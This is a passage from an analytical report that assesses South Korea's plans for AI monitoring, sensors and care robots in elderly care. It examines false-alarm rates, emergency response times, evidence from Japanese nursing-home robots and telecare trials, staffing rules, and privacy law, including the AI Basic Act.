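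To reduce false alarms, the operator can set a stricter threshold, or somebody can phone the resident before anyone sets out. In the table, the stricter threshold cuts false alarms to one per home every three months but lowers detection to 80 percent. The phone call screens out 90 percent of false alarms, but 5 percent of people in real trouble answer that they are fine.

| Arrangement | Real emergencies that get a visit | False alarms that get a visit | Share of visits that are needed | Emergencies missed |
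|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 180 | 4,800 | 3.6% | 20 |
| Stricter threshold | 160 | 1,600 | 9% | 40 |
| Confirming call | 171 | 480 | 26% | 29 |
| Both | 152 | 160 | 49% | 48 |

On these numbers, the call is a much better remedy than the stricter threshold. It removes nine tenths of the wasted visits and adds nine missed emergencies, while the stricter threshold removes two thirds and adds 20. With both in place, about half of all visits are needed, but the system misses almost a quarter of emergencies.

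The 90 percent figure is probably too high. It matches Naver's answer rate for routine calls, but false alarms tend to happen when someone is asleep, in the bath or out without their phone. 비즈한국 reported that people also answer AI calls less often than ordinary ones. If the call cleared only 60 percent of false alarms, 1,920 needless visits would remain, and about 8 percent of all visits would be necessary. In that case, a second call to a neighbour with a key might help more than better software.

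Busan has a similar system that monitors people living alone through home sensors, and the city plans to cover 750 households in 2026. *부산시, 빅데이터 기반 1인 가구 돌봄 확대…고독사 예방 강화* (정, 2026) reports that the city's control centre cut unnecessary 119 call-outs by 80.43 percent over three years. A good filter could plausibly achieve this, and in the example the same reduction would leave about 940 false call-outs. But the city gives neither the number of call-outs nor the baseline for the reduction. It also doesn't report how many necessary call-outs the filter stopped, which matters because a centre that never called 119 would eliminate all unnecessary call-outs.

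### From the alert to the patient

Busan is also one of the few places to publish a response time, an average of 15.25 minutes to respond on the scene in an emergency. There is no figure for similar people without sensors to compare this with, and the average could include a few very long waits.

Emergency crews can still be delayed after they reach the building. Seoul's fire service doesn't track the time between arriving and reaching the patient, or know how long its crews take on average to open a door, according to 류 (2026), in *이동화 서울시의원, 119 도착해도 잠긴 문 앞… 환자에게 닿는 시간은 ‘관리 밖’*. Somebody who lives alone and has lost consciousness can't let the crew in, and some apartment complexes have not agreed to give crews a pass for the main entrance. City councillor Lee Dong-hwa also worries that crews may lose time waiting for the police or hesitate because of complaints about broken doors. The fire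 chief promised to consider tracking the time to the patient.

To show that people get help sooner, the ministry's trial should record four times for each emergency: the last sign of normal activity, the alert, the arrival of help and the moment somebody reaches the resident. Software can shorten only the time between the last sign of normal activity and the alert. A key box or an emergency code for the lock might save as many minutes between arrival and reaching the resident, for very little money.

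Staffing at odd hours also matters. In Seongdong, an outside control centre watches over 3,800 people seven days a week. Because it had no access to the district's network, its staff could not easily look up these people's details at weekends and had to record results by hand. The district is now building a server to fix this.

Gwangju's Seo-gu covers the night cheaply by routing its care line to a taxi company's operators after office hours. The operators are trained and can send out officials or volunteers. In 2025 the line took 2,506 calls, and 641 led to a visit, according to 경향신문's *24시간 전화 받고 도움 주는 ‘안심콜’···광주 서구 돌봄체계 ‘눈길’*. One caller was a 93-year-old wheelchair user who hears voices and was afraid of being alone. Volunteers sat with her for almost two hours. A motion sensor would not have raised an alarm, because she was moving as usual.

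### Whether people fare better

Finding people sooner seems likely to help them. In a classic San Francisco study published in 1996, Jan Gurley and colleagues looked at people whom ambulance crews had found helpless or dead at home. Of those who had been helpless for more than 72 hours, 67 percent died, compared with 12 percent of those helpless for less than an hour. Part of this gap must come from the illnesses themselves, since someone with a massive stroke is less able to call for help and more likely to die. But lying on a floor for three days also does harm, through thirst, cold and muscle damage.

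How much an hour matters depends on the emergency. In a cardiac arrest, the chance of survival falls within minutes, so a response after an hour is too late. After a stroke, an hour can determine whether treatment is still possible. For a broken hip, cutting the wait from six hours to one spares the person a lot of pain and some complications. The road map's target could therefore help most with falls and strokes, and hardly at all with cardiac arrests.

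Trials of whole telecare packages have mostly had disappointing results. The largest, Britain's Whole System Demonstrator, randomly assigned general practices and followed about 2,600 people with social care needs. Their telecare included pendant alarms and sensors for falls, fire and movement. Adam Steventon and colleagues reported in 2013 that 46.8 percent of people with telecare went into hospital within a year, compared with 49.2 percent of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. A later British trial, ATTILA, gave 495 people with dementia either a full package of assistive technology or only basic devices such as smoke and pendant alarms. The full package did not significantly delay moves into care homes.

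These results do not rule out a benefit from the Korean smart home. The equipment tested was older and did not learn anybody's routine, and the control group in ATTILA had alarms too. Hospital admission is also an odd measure for an alarm system, because one that finds more people on the floor may send more of them to hospital. But the trials make it hard to assume that more sensors lead to better health.

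The trial in 400 homes could reliably detect only a large effect on health. Suppose the ministry gave the new system to 200 homes and left 200 with the existing service, and that about half of each group would normally go into hospital during the year. The new system would have to change that share by about 14 percentage points for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Detecting the 2.4-point difference seen in Britain would take nearly 7,000 people in each group.

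The existing service is large enough for that, since its fifth phase covers about 100,000 households, with new sensors and regular AI calls, according to 심, in *KT텔레캅, 독거노인·장애인 10만 가구에 AI 응급안전서비스 제공*. If counties receive equipment at different times for reasons unrelated to their residents' health, researchers could compare counties that have it with counties still waiting. In the 400 homes, the ministry would do better to compare how long people spend on the floor, because researchers should be able to detect a cut from several hours to one even in a small trial.

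The newest Korean evidence on outcomes comes from Naver, which sells CareCall. Its report, *NAVER CareCall Social Value Measurement* (NAVER, 2026), contains a study by Yonsei University researchers, who used public data from 2017 to 2023 to compare 43 districts that had adopted the calls with 43 similar districts that had not. They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much each group changed over time and so removes fixed differences between the two. Emergency room visits by people aged 60 and over fell by 9.2 percent in the CareCall districts relative to the others.

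This is a better design than a list of rescues, but the effect is far too big to come from CareCall alone. The study estimates that CareCall itself prevented such visits for 48 people a year, and would do so for about 24,000 if a fifth of everyone over 60 in the country used it. If the 43 districts have an average share of the country's older patients, those two numbers imply that only about 0.2 percent of their over-60s were users. Even if the calls had kept every user out of the emergency room, the total could hardly have fallen by 9.2 percent, so something else must explain most of the drop. The pandemic may be part of the explanation, since it changed hospital use in those years and did not hit every district equally.

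The study's best-known figure, that solitary deaths rose 44.2 percent less in places with CareCall, has a weaker basis. It compares two provinces or large cities with two others and covers people of all ages. With so few places, one local policy or a change in how officials record such deaths could account for the whole difference. The researchers say the result shows only a potential contribution.

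They also valued the service's benefits at 14.4 billion won, using a survey of the institutions that use it. About three quarters of this comes from preventing suicides and solitary deaths. The calculation treats each detected risk as a death prevented entirely by CareCall. Most people at risk would not have died that year, and detecting a risk doesn't remove it, so the true figure is probably far lower.

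### Nights in care facilities

In a care facility, staff are nearby, so finding an emergency sooner is more likely to bring help sooner. If staff make rounds every two hours, they find an emergency that occurs at a random time after one hour on average, and three quarters of such emergencies go unfound for more than 30 minutes. Hourly rounds would halve the average delay, but they would double the work and wake more residents.

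Sensors can do much better, as long as the facility doesn't rely on them completely. Suppose they detect 90 percent of events and a worker arrives five minutes after an alert. The next round finds the other 10 percent. If rounds are T minutes apart, the average wait is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × T/2 minutes. For a ten-hour night this gives:

| Arrangement | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds every two hours, no sensors | 60 minutes | 2 hours |
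| Sensors, no rounds until morning | 34.5 minutes | 10 hours |
| Sensors and one round in the middle of the night | 19.5 minutes | 5 hours |
| Sensors and rounds every two hours | 10.5 minutes | 2 hours |

Replacing all the rounds with sensors shortens the average wait but makes the longest waits much longer than they are today. Adding one round in the middle of the night cuts the average by another 15 minutes and halves the longest wait. Residents whose sensors often fail, or who could not survive a long delay, should probably keep the two-hourly rounds.

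Workers on rounds also notice problems that sensors aren't built to detect. A worker who opens the door may find that the room is cold, that a resident's breathing sounds different from last night, that someone is lying awake and crying, or that the sensor has come unplugged. A fair trial would count these discoveries before the facility gives up the rounds.

Preventing falls is harder than finding people who have fallen, and two hospital trials found no clear benefit from alarms. Ronald Shorr and colleagues (2012) ran a trial in an American hospital in which randomly chosen nursing units greatly increased their use of bed alarms. Their patients fell about as often as those in the other units. Opinder Sahota and colleagues (2014) gave hospital patients in England bed and chair sensors that alerted nurses by pager, and found no clear reduction in falls. Hospital patients are more acutely ill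 than most care home residents and have shorter stays, so a night worker who has known a resident for years might make better use of the same alarm.

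## Whether sensors and robots reduce the work of caring

The ministry justifies its plan largely by the shortage of care workers, so it matters whether sensors and robots save work, even though a care facility might buy sensors just for the faster alarms. The best evidence comes from Japan, where the government has subsidised the development of care robots since 2013 and their purchase since 2015.

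### What Japanese nursing homes bought

Japan's central government gives its 47 prefectures money to improve long-term care, and they can use some of it to help nursing homes buy robots. In 2017 the subsidy typically covered half the price, up to 100,000 yen (roughly 1,000 dollars) per robot, and went to the homes that applied first. The ceiling rose to 300,000 yen in 2018, and by 2019 all but four prefectures offered subsidies.

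A grant of 100,000 yen can pay for half of a cheap bed sensor but covers little of the price of a lifting machine. In *Robots and labor in the service sector*, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) analysed a 2017 national survey of 857 nursing homes, 26 percent of which had some kind of robot. As these prices would suggest, monitoring devices were the most common, in 14.9 percent of homes. Machines for moving residents were in 7.7 percent, and more than half of these were the kind that a worker wears. Robots that help residents walk, bathe or use the toilet were in 5.3 percent, and robots that talk were in 2.8 percent.

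Because Japanese statistics count monitoring devices as care robots, a Japanese finding about "robots" in nursing homes is mostly a finding about sensors.

### How subsidies can replace an experiment

Homes with robots employed 47.7 care workers on average, compared with 40.4 at homes without them. This doesn't show that robots create jobs. The homes with robots were larger, and they were more likely to have a personnel manager (67.5 percent, against 58.0) and to be raising wages to keep staff (59 percent, against 45). Good management could explain both the robots and the extra staff.

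Assigning robots to homes by lottery would solve the problem. There was no lottery, so the researchers used an instrumental variable, something that makes homes more likely to buy a robot but does not otherwise affect their staffing. They chose the number of robots each prefecture planned to subsidise in 2017, divided by its number of nursing homes. This ratio ranged from zero to 1.16, with an average of 0.21.

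The method can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose that 20 percent of homes have a robot in a prefecture without subsidies, that 30 percent do in a prefecture with generous ones, and that homes in the second prefecture have 2 percent more staff on average. If the two prefectures are otherwise alike, the subsidies must have caused the difference in staffing, and only through the extra tenth of homes that bought a robot because of them. To raise the average by 2 percent, those homes must have 20 percent more staff than they would without a robot.

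The method divides the 2 percent by 0.1, which also makes any error in that figure ten times larger. If homes in the generous prefecture would have had 1 percent more staff anyway, the estimate is off by ten percentage points.

In the real data, each additional 0.1 planned robots per home raised the share of homes with a robot by about 4.3 percentage points. The F-statistic, which measures how strongly the instrument predicts purchases, was 73, above the minimum of 10 that economists usually want. So the subsidies clearly led homes to buy robots.

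It is less certain that they affected staffing only through robots. Prefectures build their plans from municipal ones, and municipalities start by asking nursing homes what they intend to buy. A high number of planned purchases may therefore partly reflect how ambitious the homes are, and ambitious homes may also be better at hiring. The money for robots also comes from a larger fund, which prefectures can spend on recruiting workers or improving buildings.

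Eggleston and colleagues adjust for spending on both and show that labour markets looked similar in prefectures with and without subsidies. But with only 47 prefectures, this check could miss quite large differences.

The result also depends heavily on the adjustments. With none, the estimate for care workers is negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. It becomes clearly positive only when the researchers adjust for how many residents each home has and how frail they are. These adjustments make sense, since a larger home needs more staff, but a result that held either way would be more convincing. The researchers could not repeat the analysis for 2018 because so many prefectures offered subsidies by then that the instrument was too weak.

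### More staff, mostly on flexible contracts

The table compares the adjusted difference between homes with the estimate based on subsidies. The ranges are calculated from the paper's standard errors. The staffing figures are the paper's logarithmic estimates interpreted as percentages, which is how the researchers interpret them.

| Outcome in homes with robots | Simple comparison | Estimate based on subsidies | 95 percent range |
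|---|---|---|---|
| Care workers | +4% | +28% | +13% to +42% |
| Nurses | +7% | +39% | +14% to +63% |
| All staff | +6% | +26% | +5% to +46% |
| Care workers in regular jobs | +3% | −8% | −32% to +16% |
| Managers who call retention a problem | −2 points | −26 points | −50 to −2 points |

All of the growth was in non-regular jobs, which are often part-time and come with fewer benefits. The paper reports that the number of non-regular care workers about doubled, from an average of 12 per home, but an exact conversion of its estimate gives nearly three times as many.

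It is hard to believe that a few bed sensors had such a large effect. Twelve more people working 20 hours a week at the average 2017 wage of 965 yen an hour would cost a home about 12 million yen a year, and the study found no clear increase in revenue. A home could probably afford the extra wages only if it also employed fewer regular staff.

The direction of the result is more believable than its size, since neither method suggests that homes with robots employed fewer people. But Eggleston and colleagues had no data on hours worked, and they acknowledge that the effect on full-time-equivalent staffing may be neutral.

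Without data on hours, the study can't show whether robots reduced the amount of paid work. For example, a home with 30 regular care workers on 40 hours a week and 12 non-regular workers on 20 has 1,440 hours of paid work a week. If the regular staff shrinks by 8 percent and the non-regular staff doubles, as the central estimates suggest, the total rises by roughly 10 percent. If the non-regular staff doubles but the regular staff shrinks by 32 percent, the bottom of the range, the total falls by roughly 10 percent.

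The evidence on retention is also uncertain. It comes from managers, about a third of whom called retention a problem. The estimated improvement ranges from almost none to larger than the problem itself. Staff turnover was lower in homes with robots, but the difference could be due to chance. In a Japanese government survey, 14.3 percent of people who had left care jobs gave back pain as a reason, so machines that ended back pain would not address most of the reasons people quit.

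The university describes the findings more confidently than the paper does. *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, from Shorenstein APARC, the Stanford research centre where Eggleston works, describes the study as isolating the causal effect by comparing "staffing trends". But the survey draws a new sample every year and cannot follow a home from year to year, so the study has data from only one point in time and cannot measure trends.

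### Why extra staff would not close Korea's gap

KDI's estimate of a shortage of 990,000 workers depends on how many workers each client needs. If homes with robots employ more people for the same number of residents, the shortage grows, even though the residents may get better care and the workers may have easier jobs.

Extra staff in one home may also come from another home nearby. Suppose a facility in Mokpo buys lifting equipment and five care workers move there from a competitor. A survey of individual homes would record this as a success for robots because the facility has solved its staff shortage, but the competitor's shortage has got worse and South Korea has the same number of care workers.

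Robots would increase the national supply of care workers if they kept people in the occupation who would otherwise have left. This is the best argument the ministry could draw from the Japanese results, but nobody has shown that robots cut departures from the occupation by even one percentage point. If a workforce loses 15 percent a year and recruitment stays the same, cutting the loss to 14 percent eventually makes the workforce about 7 percent larger. For the 710,000 care workers KDI counted in 2023, that would mean about 50,000 more, not far below the 63,000 foreign workers KDI thinks care facilities could hire.

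### Where the saved time went

The Japanese researchers also surveyed nursing homes themselves in early 2020 and 2022, following the same homes across both surveys. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) found that robots did a growing share of the tasks they were built for, and that care workers put more of their effort into "human touch" work.

The staffing effects were much smaller than in the 2017 study. According to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, homes had an average of 7.7 monitoring robots in 2020. Doubling that number was associated with about 3 percent more caregiving staff, or 1.2 people. Fewer employees left as homes added robots, and again the pattern was strongest for non-regular staff.

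Homes with more robots, especially monitoring robots, used restraints less and had fewer cases of pressure sores. But homes with more mobility robots, which help residents move about, had more falls, perhaps partly because some residents who would previously have stayed in a chair were walking more. A facility that buys mobility robots would still need to watch the people using them.

These are associations, as the researchers acknowledge. A new manager might buy sensors and discourage restraints in the same year, and the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted staffing between the two surveys. The smaller effects are still more credible than the 2017 ones, because the researchers could compare each home with its own past.

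Eggleston presented the Japanese evidence to a Korean audience in a September 2025 webinar. According to SNU AIHC's *Long-term care and the potential benefits of AI-enabled robotics* (2025), a summary from Seoul National University's centre for AI in health and care, the talk's main point was that robots should add to what people can do, not replace them. The health minister now describes the road map in much the same way. The Japanese findings also fit the ministry's promise of more time for each resident better than they fit KDI's hope that each worker will care for more people.

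Robots may also raise productivity slightly. The American think tank ITIF reports in *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024) that productivity and revenue rose by 2 percent in the Japanese homes after they adopted robots. If the whole productivity gain came from reducing worker time per client, and home care achieved the same reduction, South Korea would need about 34,000 fewer care workers in 2043. Closing the gap through technology alone would require cutting worker time per client by 58 percent.

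### Minutes saved at night

*Toward a Sustainable Care Robot Ecosystem* describes a Korean nursing home that introduced night monitoring and cut the time staff spent on patrols from 110 minutes a day to 20. Staff also reached residents at risk in under 30 seconds on average, down from three minutes.

For one worker on a ten-hour night shift, 90 minutes is 15 percent of the shift, enough for that worker to notice. If a home has 20 care workers who each work eight hours in a day, 90 minutes is about 0.9 percent of their combined time.

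Getting this result also took effort. Staff struggled to decide which of several heavy tasks to tackle, and the device's safety and usability had to be evaluated at length before it was chosen. Later adjustments to the system removed 62 percent of unnecessary patrol alarms, so the first version must have sent staff to many rooms unnecessarily. A county facility without anyone to make such adjustments might save much less.

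Figures from sellers need more caution. The head of INFIC, a Japanese company that sells sensors and runs about 40 care facilities, said in Asia Business Daily's *"Don't Change Jobs Elsewhere" Threats* that its system had improved the efficiency of night shifts by 97.5 percent. The figure probably refers to a single task, such as room checks, because cutting a whole night's work by that much would reduce a ten-hour shift to 15 minutes. INFIC has also started a business that trains care workers to use the sensors, which suggests that staff need more than a quick introduction.

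Workers seem less impressed by the sensors than managers are. In January 2020 the Japanese researchers surveyed more than 700 nursing home managers, and 72 percent agreed that monitoring robots relieve workers' mental stress. In a government survey of workers who had used such devices, 42 percent said the devices reduced their psychological burden, and 32 percent said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms. The questions were not identical, but the managers were judging somebody else's stress. Since only about a third of users reported fewer visits, many homes have probably kept their regular rounds after adding sensors.

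### Lifting machines: less strain, not always less time

A lifting machine can protect workers' backs without saving any time. Suppose two workers need three minutes to move a resident from the bed to a wheelchair by hand, for a total of six minutes of working time. One worker with a machine saves a minute if the move takes five minutes, but adds two if it takes eight because the worker first has to fetch the machine from another floor.

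A machine also lets one worker start a transfer at once. Where a transfer takes two people, the first worker and the resident often have to wait for the second worker to finish elsewhere. At night, when one person may be alone on a floor, avoiding that wait can matter more than the extra minutes.

A Japanese government pilot in 40 nursing homes found mixed results. Lifting aids helped prevent pain among care workers, but the larger, non-wearable machines took time to use. Some workers thought the slower transfers were safer and gave them more chance to talk with the resident. Managers reported that monitoring robots let one person help where several had gone before, but did not reduce the time needed.

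Hasanat Alamgir and colleagues (2009) timed transfers in Canadian care facilities and found that lifts that run on a ceiling rail were faster than lifts that staff wheel across the floor. A ceiling lift is already in place at the bed. Installing this older technology in more rooms might therefore provide some of the benefits that Korean developers seek from new robots.

Many tests of newer machines measure only how hard the work feels. In one test at Kyung Hee University, 15 care workers moved healthy adults with a two-armed robot and rated the effort compared with lifting by hand. Such ratings can show whether a design is worth developing further. But healthy adults can follow instructions, hold their heads up and stay calm when a machine lifts them, so the test can't show how long a transfer takes with a frail resident who has dementia.

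There is also little good research on robots that move around. A Korean review, *돌봄 로봇을 활용한 중재 효과에 대한 체계적 고찰* (2025), searched foreign studies from the previous ten years. Only six of the 106 papers it found met its criteria, and three of those six were in the highest class of evidence. Lee, Kim and Yu, in *The impact of care robots on older adults*, reviewed 41 studies of care robots more broadly and found benefits for depression and quality of life. They focused mainly on the older people using the robots, so their review is of limited help in judging whether the robots save staff time.

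### The work that robots bring with them

In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright describes the months he spent in a Japanese nursing home while it tried out three robots. One of them, Hug, was a machine for lifting residents. Staff soon stopped using it because wheeling it from room to room took too long and it suited only some residents. They also found that it reduced their contact with the people they were lifting.

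Pepper, a humanoid, was supposed to lead exercise sessions, but a care worker stood next to it, copying its movements and repeating its instructions so that residents would join in. Paro, a robotic seal, comforted some residents, but one resident became so attached to it that staff had to manage the attachment. Care workers also had to charge, clean, move and store all three robots.

Wright studied one home with machines from the 2010s, and a bed sensor needs far less attention than a humanoid. But Wright could see work that a survey of managers easily misses. A manager may count the exercise session as a task the robot has taken over, although a worker is still in the room throughout.

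Reviews of research elsewhere, cited by Eggleston and colleagues, also describe extra work from technical faults, maintenance and helping residents deal with the robots. One found that many nursing staff want robots as assistants, but that few studies show a consistent fall in workload. Staff were most open to robots for heavy lifting and indirect tasks such as deliveries, and more worried about robots taking over bathing, feeding or keeping residents company.

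A Korean facility can estimate this extra work before it buys a machine. If a machine saves two minutes on each of 20 transfers a day, it saves 40 minutes. If staff then spend 15 minutes fetching and charging it, 10 minutes cleaning it and 5 minutes on its records, the net saving is 10 minutes. With five transfers a day, the machine would take more time than it saved.

### Japan's lower staffing minimums

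Better equipment reduces the number of workers a facility must employ only if the staffing rules change. Japan has changed them in two steps.

A traditional special nursing home, the main type of public long-term care home, normally needs two staff at night for 26 to 60 residents. Since April 2021, it has needed only 1.6 if it has sensors for every resident and communication equipment for every night worker. The home must also try out the arrangement first and set up a committee to check on safety and workload. The 1.6 is an average over a 16-hour period, so the home must provide 25.6 hours of staffing instead of 32, and one worker must be there throughout.

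This saves 6.4 hours a night but does not necessarily reduce the total hours worked. Japanese homes must still have at least one full-time-equivalent care worker or nurse for every three residents. A home at that minimum would have to move the 6.4 hours to the daytime, which may be a good use of them because more residents are awake then.

The second change does lower the total number of workers required. Since April 2024, private care homes have needed only 0.9 workers for every three residents if they use several technologies and can show from a trial that neither care nor working conditions have suffered. For a home with 60 residents, the minimum falls from 20 full-time workers to 18.

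Even so, lowering the staffing minimum frees few workers if most homes employ well above it. The custodial homes in the 2017 study had one care worker or nurse for every 1.2 residents, far more than the rule requires. That ratio overstates staffing, because the survey counted each part-timer as one worker and included some staff who worked in day care or home care. But managers who need more than the minimum to wash and feed everyone will not cut staff just because the rule allows it.

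Japan is still short of care staff. *2025 年度 特別養護老人ホームの人材確保に関する調査について* (溝川, 2026) reports a survey of special nursing homes by the Welfare and Medical Service Agency (WAM), a public lender, in late 2025. The share of homes short of staff had fallen by five percentage points in a year, to 64.0 percent, but the average shortage had grown from 3.6 workers to 5.5. Only about a quarter of the organisations replied, according to WAM's *2025年度 特別養護老人ホームの人材確保に関する調査結果* (2026), and those with staffing problems may have been more likely to reply.

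A decade of subsidies and two rounds of easier rules were not enough to end the shortage, although it might have been worse without the technology. Japanese homes have also turned to foreign workers. About 16 percent of the homes in the 2017 study had hired any, while 65.1 percent of those in WAM's survey employed some. The two surveys covered somewhat different homes, but the increase is too large to be explained by that difference.

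South Korea has instead raised its staffing requirement. Since 2025 a nursing home has needed one care worker for every 2.1 residents, rather than one for every 2.3, which increases the required number of workers by almost 10 percent. Relaxing the rule by a tenth for homes with sensors, as Japan did for private homes in 2024, would cancel out that increase in those homes. The ministry would need good evidence that residents do as well with fewer staff, and neither Japanese study provides it. The 2017 study did not measure the quality of care, and the later surveys linked robots to better care but also to more staff.

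### What Korean facilities reported to KDI

In KDI's 2025 survey, 89.1 percent of 330 care facilities said they needed care robots, but only about 21 (6.4 percent) had any. All 330 had room for at least 80 residents, according to Dong-Ilbo's *초고령화에 2043년 요양보호사 99만명 부족…외국인-로봇 활용 필요* (2026). Many Korean nursing homes are much smaller, and in Japan larger homes were more likely to buy robots, so the share among all Korean facilities is probably below 6.4 percent.

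This is far below the 26 percent that Japan had reached eight years earlier, but the Japanese figure includes bed sensors. If KDI's facilities counted only machines that move or handle people, a fairer comparison would be the 7.7 percent of Japanese homes with transfer robots in 2017.

Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that 60 percent of responding facilities said robots for moving residents had cut the workload by at least half, the most encouraging figure in the survey. But only about 21 of the 330 facilities had a robot of any kind, so either the answers came from that small group or most of them were guesses about machines the facility had never used.

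If 20 facilities with experience using robots answered and 12 reported a halved workload, the true share among similar facilities could be from about 36 to 81 percent. These facilities would also have chosen to buy a robot, presumably because they expected it to help. A facility that had tried one and returned it might not be counted as a user.

The answer came from facilities, so a manager or administrator probably gave it, not the worker who does the lifting. It also concerned burden, which can mean time, physical effort or worry about dropping somebody. A worker whose back no longer hurts may well say the burden has halved even if the transfer takes a minute longer. That would be a real benefit, especially in a workforce where most people are over 60, but it would not allow a manager to schedule fewer workers.

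Even if lifting machines really do halve the time, they would directly help with only one of the workers' tasks, and only in nursing homes, while most of the shortage is in home care. An earlier ministry forecast for 2027, which Asia Business Daily cites, put the shortage at 75,699 care workers, with 60,559 of them, or four fifths, in home care.

The ministry's trial in 12 facilities could produce much better evidence at little extra cost by using a method already tried in Kanagawa prefecture, next to Tokyo. Researchers at the Kanagawa University of Human Services analysed surveys of care workers from before and after facilities received a robot. They adjusted for each worker's age, sex, height, weight and experience, because these affect how hard a worker finds a given lift.

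The Korean trial could also time staff at work, including when they fetch, charge and clean the machines. It should record payroll hours, which the Japanese researchers lacked, and ask workers who leave whether they are going to another care job. Some of the 12 facilities would need to wait a few months for their equipment, so that researchers could separate the effect of the machines from that of a new manager, a pay rise or a bad flu season.

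## Privacy, consent and human contact

A sensor can save a night worker a trip to the bedroom only by recording what the worker would have gone to see. A worker who looks in on a sleeping woman sees her for a few seconds and has probably forgotten it by breakfast, whereas a bed sensor records her breathing all night, and other people can look up the record, copy it and compare it with last month's.

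### What a day at home reveals

The smart home's software will analyse what residents say to the AI as well as their habits and health, according to 이 (2026), in *“갑자기 실직” 사연만 말해도 AI가 혜택 추천… 2029년 원클릭 신청*. Each kind of record has a use in care, but it can also reveal things the resident never meant to share:

| Record | Use in care | What else it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Bed sensor or radar | Breathing, getting up at night | Whether somebody else sleeps there |
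| Bathroom movement | Falls, signs of infection | Bowel and bladder trouble |
| Smart diaper | Who needs changing | How often somebody is incontinent |
| Front door | Wandering at night | When the home is empty |
| Lamps and plugs | Signs of normal activity | Saving on heat and light |
| Conversation | Mood, pain, confusion | Debts, family quarrels, opinions of the care worker |

In the trial, NHN's platform collects the readings and the security firm SK Shieldus handles alerts, which may also go to support workers and relatives. Under the road map, the Korea Social Security Information Service will manage the data, according to 신, and developers of new care technology will use data from the field, as 오마이뉴스 reports. The companies have not published a list of who can open which record. A guard sending a patrol car needs the address and the type of alarm, but not a month of toilet records or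 what the resident said about her son.

Companion devices collect much of the same information. The Hyodol doll, which has about 13,000 users, contains a radar sensor and asks its owner every day about sleep, meals, mood and medicine. Relatives and care managers can check on the owner in real time through an app, according to Seoul National University's summary of a talk by the head of the company.

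오마이뉴스 describes the road map in detail but gives no time limit for keeping any of these records. Korean law requires organisations to destroy personal data they no longer need, but a system that learns a resident's routine can always use more data. The time limit should therefore depend on what each record is used for. A movement sensor that reports every minute produces 525,600 readings a year. Detecting that a resident is getting up later and later requires only the time of the first bathroom visit each day, or 365 figures a year. The operator could keep the full readings for a few weeks, in case it has to investigate a missed emergency, and then delete everything except the daily figures. It could also keep a note that a resident mentioned chest pain and delete the recording.

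### What sensors spare people

Older people who need care already give up a lot of privacy. A worker who does rounds every two hours opens a resident's door about five times in a ten-hour night, or more than 1,800 times a year, and sometimes checks the diaper of somebody who is dry. A moisture sensor could make most of those checks unnecessary. Radar can detect a person lying on the bathroom floor without taking a picture of them undressed. Speakers at the Seoul National University symposium preferred radar and other contactless sensors to cameras for this reason.

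Sensors may also let older people keep living alone when their children would otherwise insist on a nursing home, and some may well prefer a door sensor to a bedroom shared with strangers. But this is a reason to accept sensors only if the person would have to move without them, and in the British ATTILA trial a full set of devices did not significantly delay moves into care homes.

Written records can embarrass people too. A resident may not mind a familiar night worker seeing them in bed, but would hate their son to read that they wet the bed four times last week. The people running the trial should ask residents which they mind more.

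### What Korean law already requires

South Korea's general data protection law, the Personal Information Protection Act, treats health data as sensitive. An organisation normally needs separate consent to use them unless a statute allows it, and people can withdraw their consent. Since March 2024, people have been able to ask for an explanation of a decision that a fully automated system made about them. They can refuse such a decision if it seriously affects their rights or duties, unless it is based on their consent. Smart-home monitoring will probably be based on consent, so a resident who objects to a decision would have to withdraw consent to the monitoring itself.

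The act lets researchers, including companies developing products, use personal data without consent if they replace names and other identifying details. But a daily routine is hard to disguise. Only 100 homes in Yeongam are in the trial, so a neighbour who knew when a resident was in hospital could probably recognise that person's record from the days without movement. The personal data service promised for 2027 would let residents see their records and agree to further uses. It would help more if residents could also refuse to have their data used for product development without losing the monitoring.

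The AI Basic Act, South Korea's framework law on AI, took effect on 22 January 2026. It sets stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas such as health care, medical devices and decisions by public bodies. The list does not explicitly include long-term care. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양승엽, 2025) criticises the act for not mentioning social security, which the European Union's AI Act at least does. But the European passage concerns AI that decides who gets a benefit, so it would matter more for welfare offices than for fall sensors.

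A supplier has to work out before launch whether its product is high-impact. 이근우 (2026), a lawyer writing in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, explains that under the government's guidelines this depends first on the area of use and then on how serious the risk is, including how far a person really steps in. Kim Kyung-man, who heads AI policy at the science ministry, gave a narrower definition in January, saying the category covers only fully automatic systems with no human involvement, according to ZDNet Korea. By that definition, the smart home is not high-impact, because a worker or guard decides what to do about each alert. 이근우 warns that a person's name on the approval form may not be enough if that person simply accepts whatever the AI produces.

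Neither interpretation deals well with a missed emergency. Somebody can judge whether an alarm is right, but has nothing to review if the software doesn't raise one. The decision not to alert is therefore fully automatic, and a resident could die as a result. The road map promises human supervision according to risk, but this would help only if somebody also regularly checked on homes where the software had reported nothing.

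Suppliers of high-impact AI must manage the risks, be able to explain the main criteria behind a result, protect users and publish contact details for the person in charge of oversight. Breaking the act can lead to a fine of up to 30 million won, but the government has suspended enforcement for at least a year, according to 경향신문's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’*. The suspension could last through part or all of the 2027 trial. 조 (2026) reports in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* that companies are still confused about what counts as high-impact.

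The act gives residents very little protection. It covers companies that supply AI services, such as NHN, but probably not a nursing home that buys a monitoring system for its own night staff. In a January 2026 interview, *‘영향받는 자’의 권리*, Jang Yeo-kyung of the Institute for Digital Rights in Seoul said the act's biggest problem is that it exempts hospitals and companies that use AI. Jang wants "affected persons", meaning anyone on whom others use an AI system, to have the right to find out whether their data has trained an AI, to opt out, and to have the algorithm explained to them.

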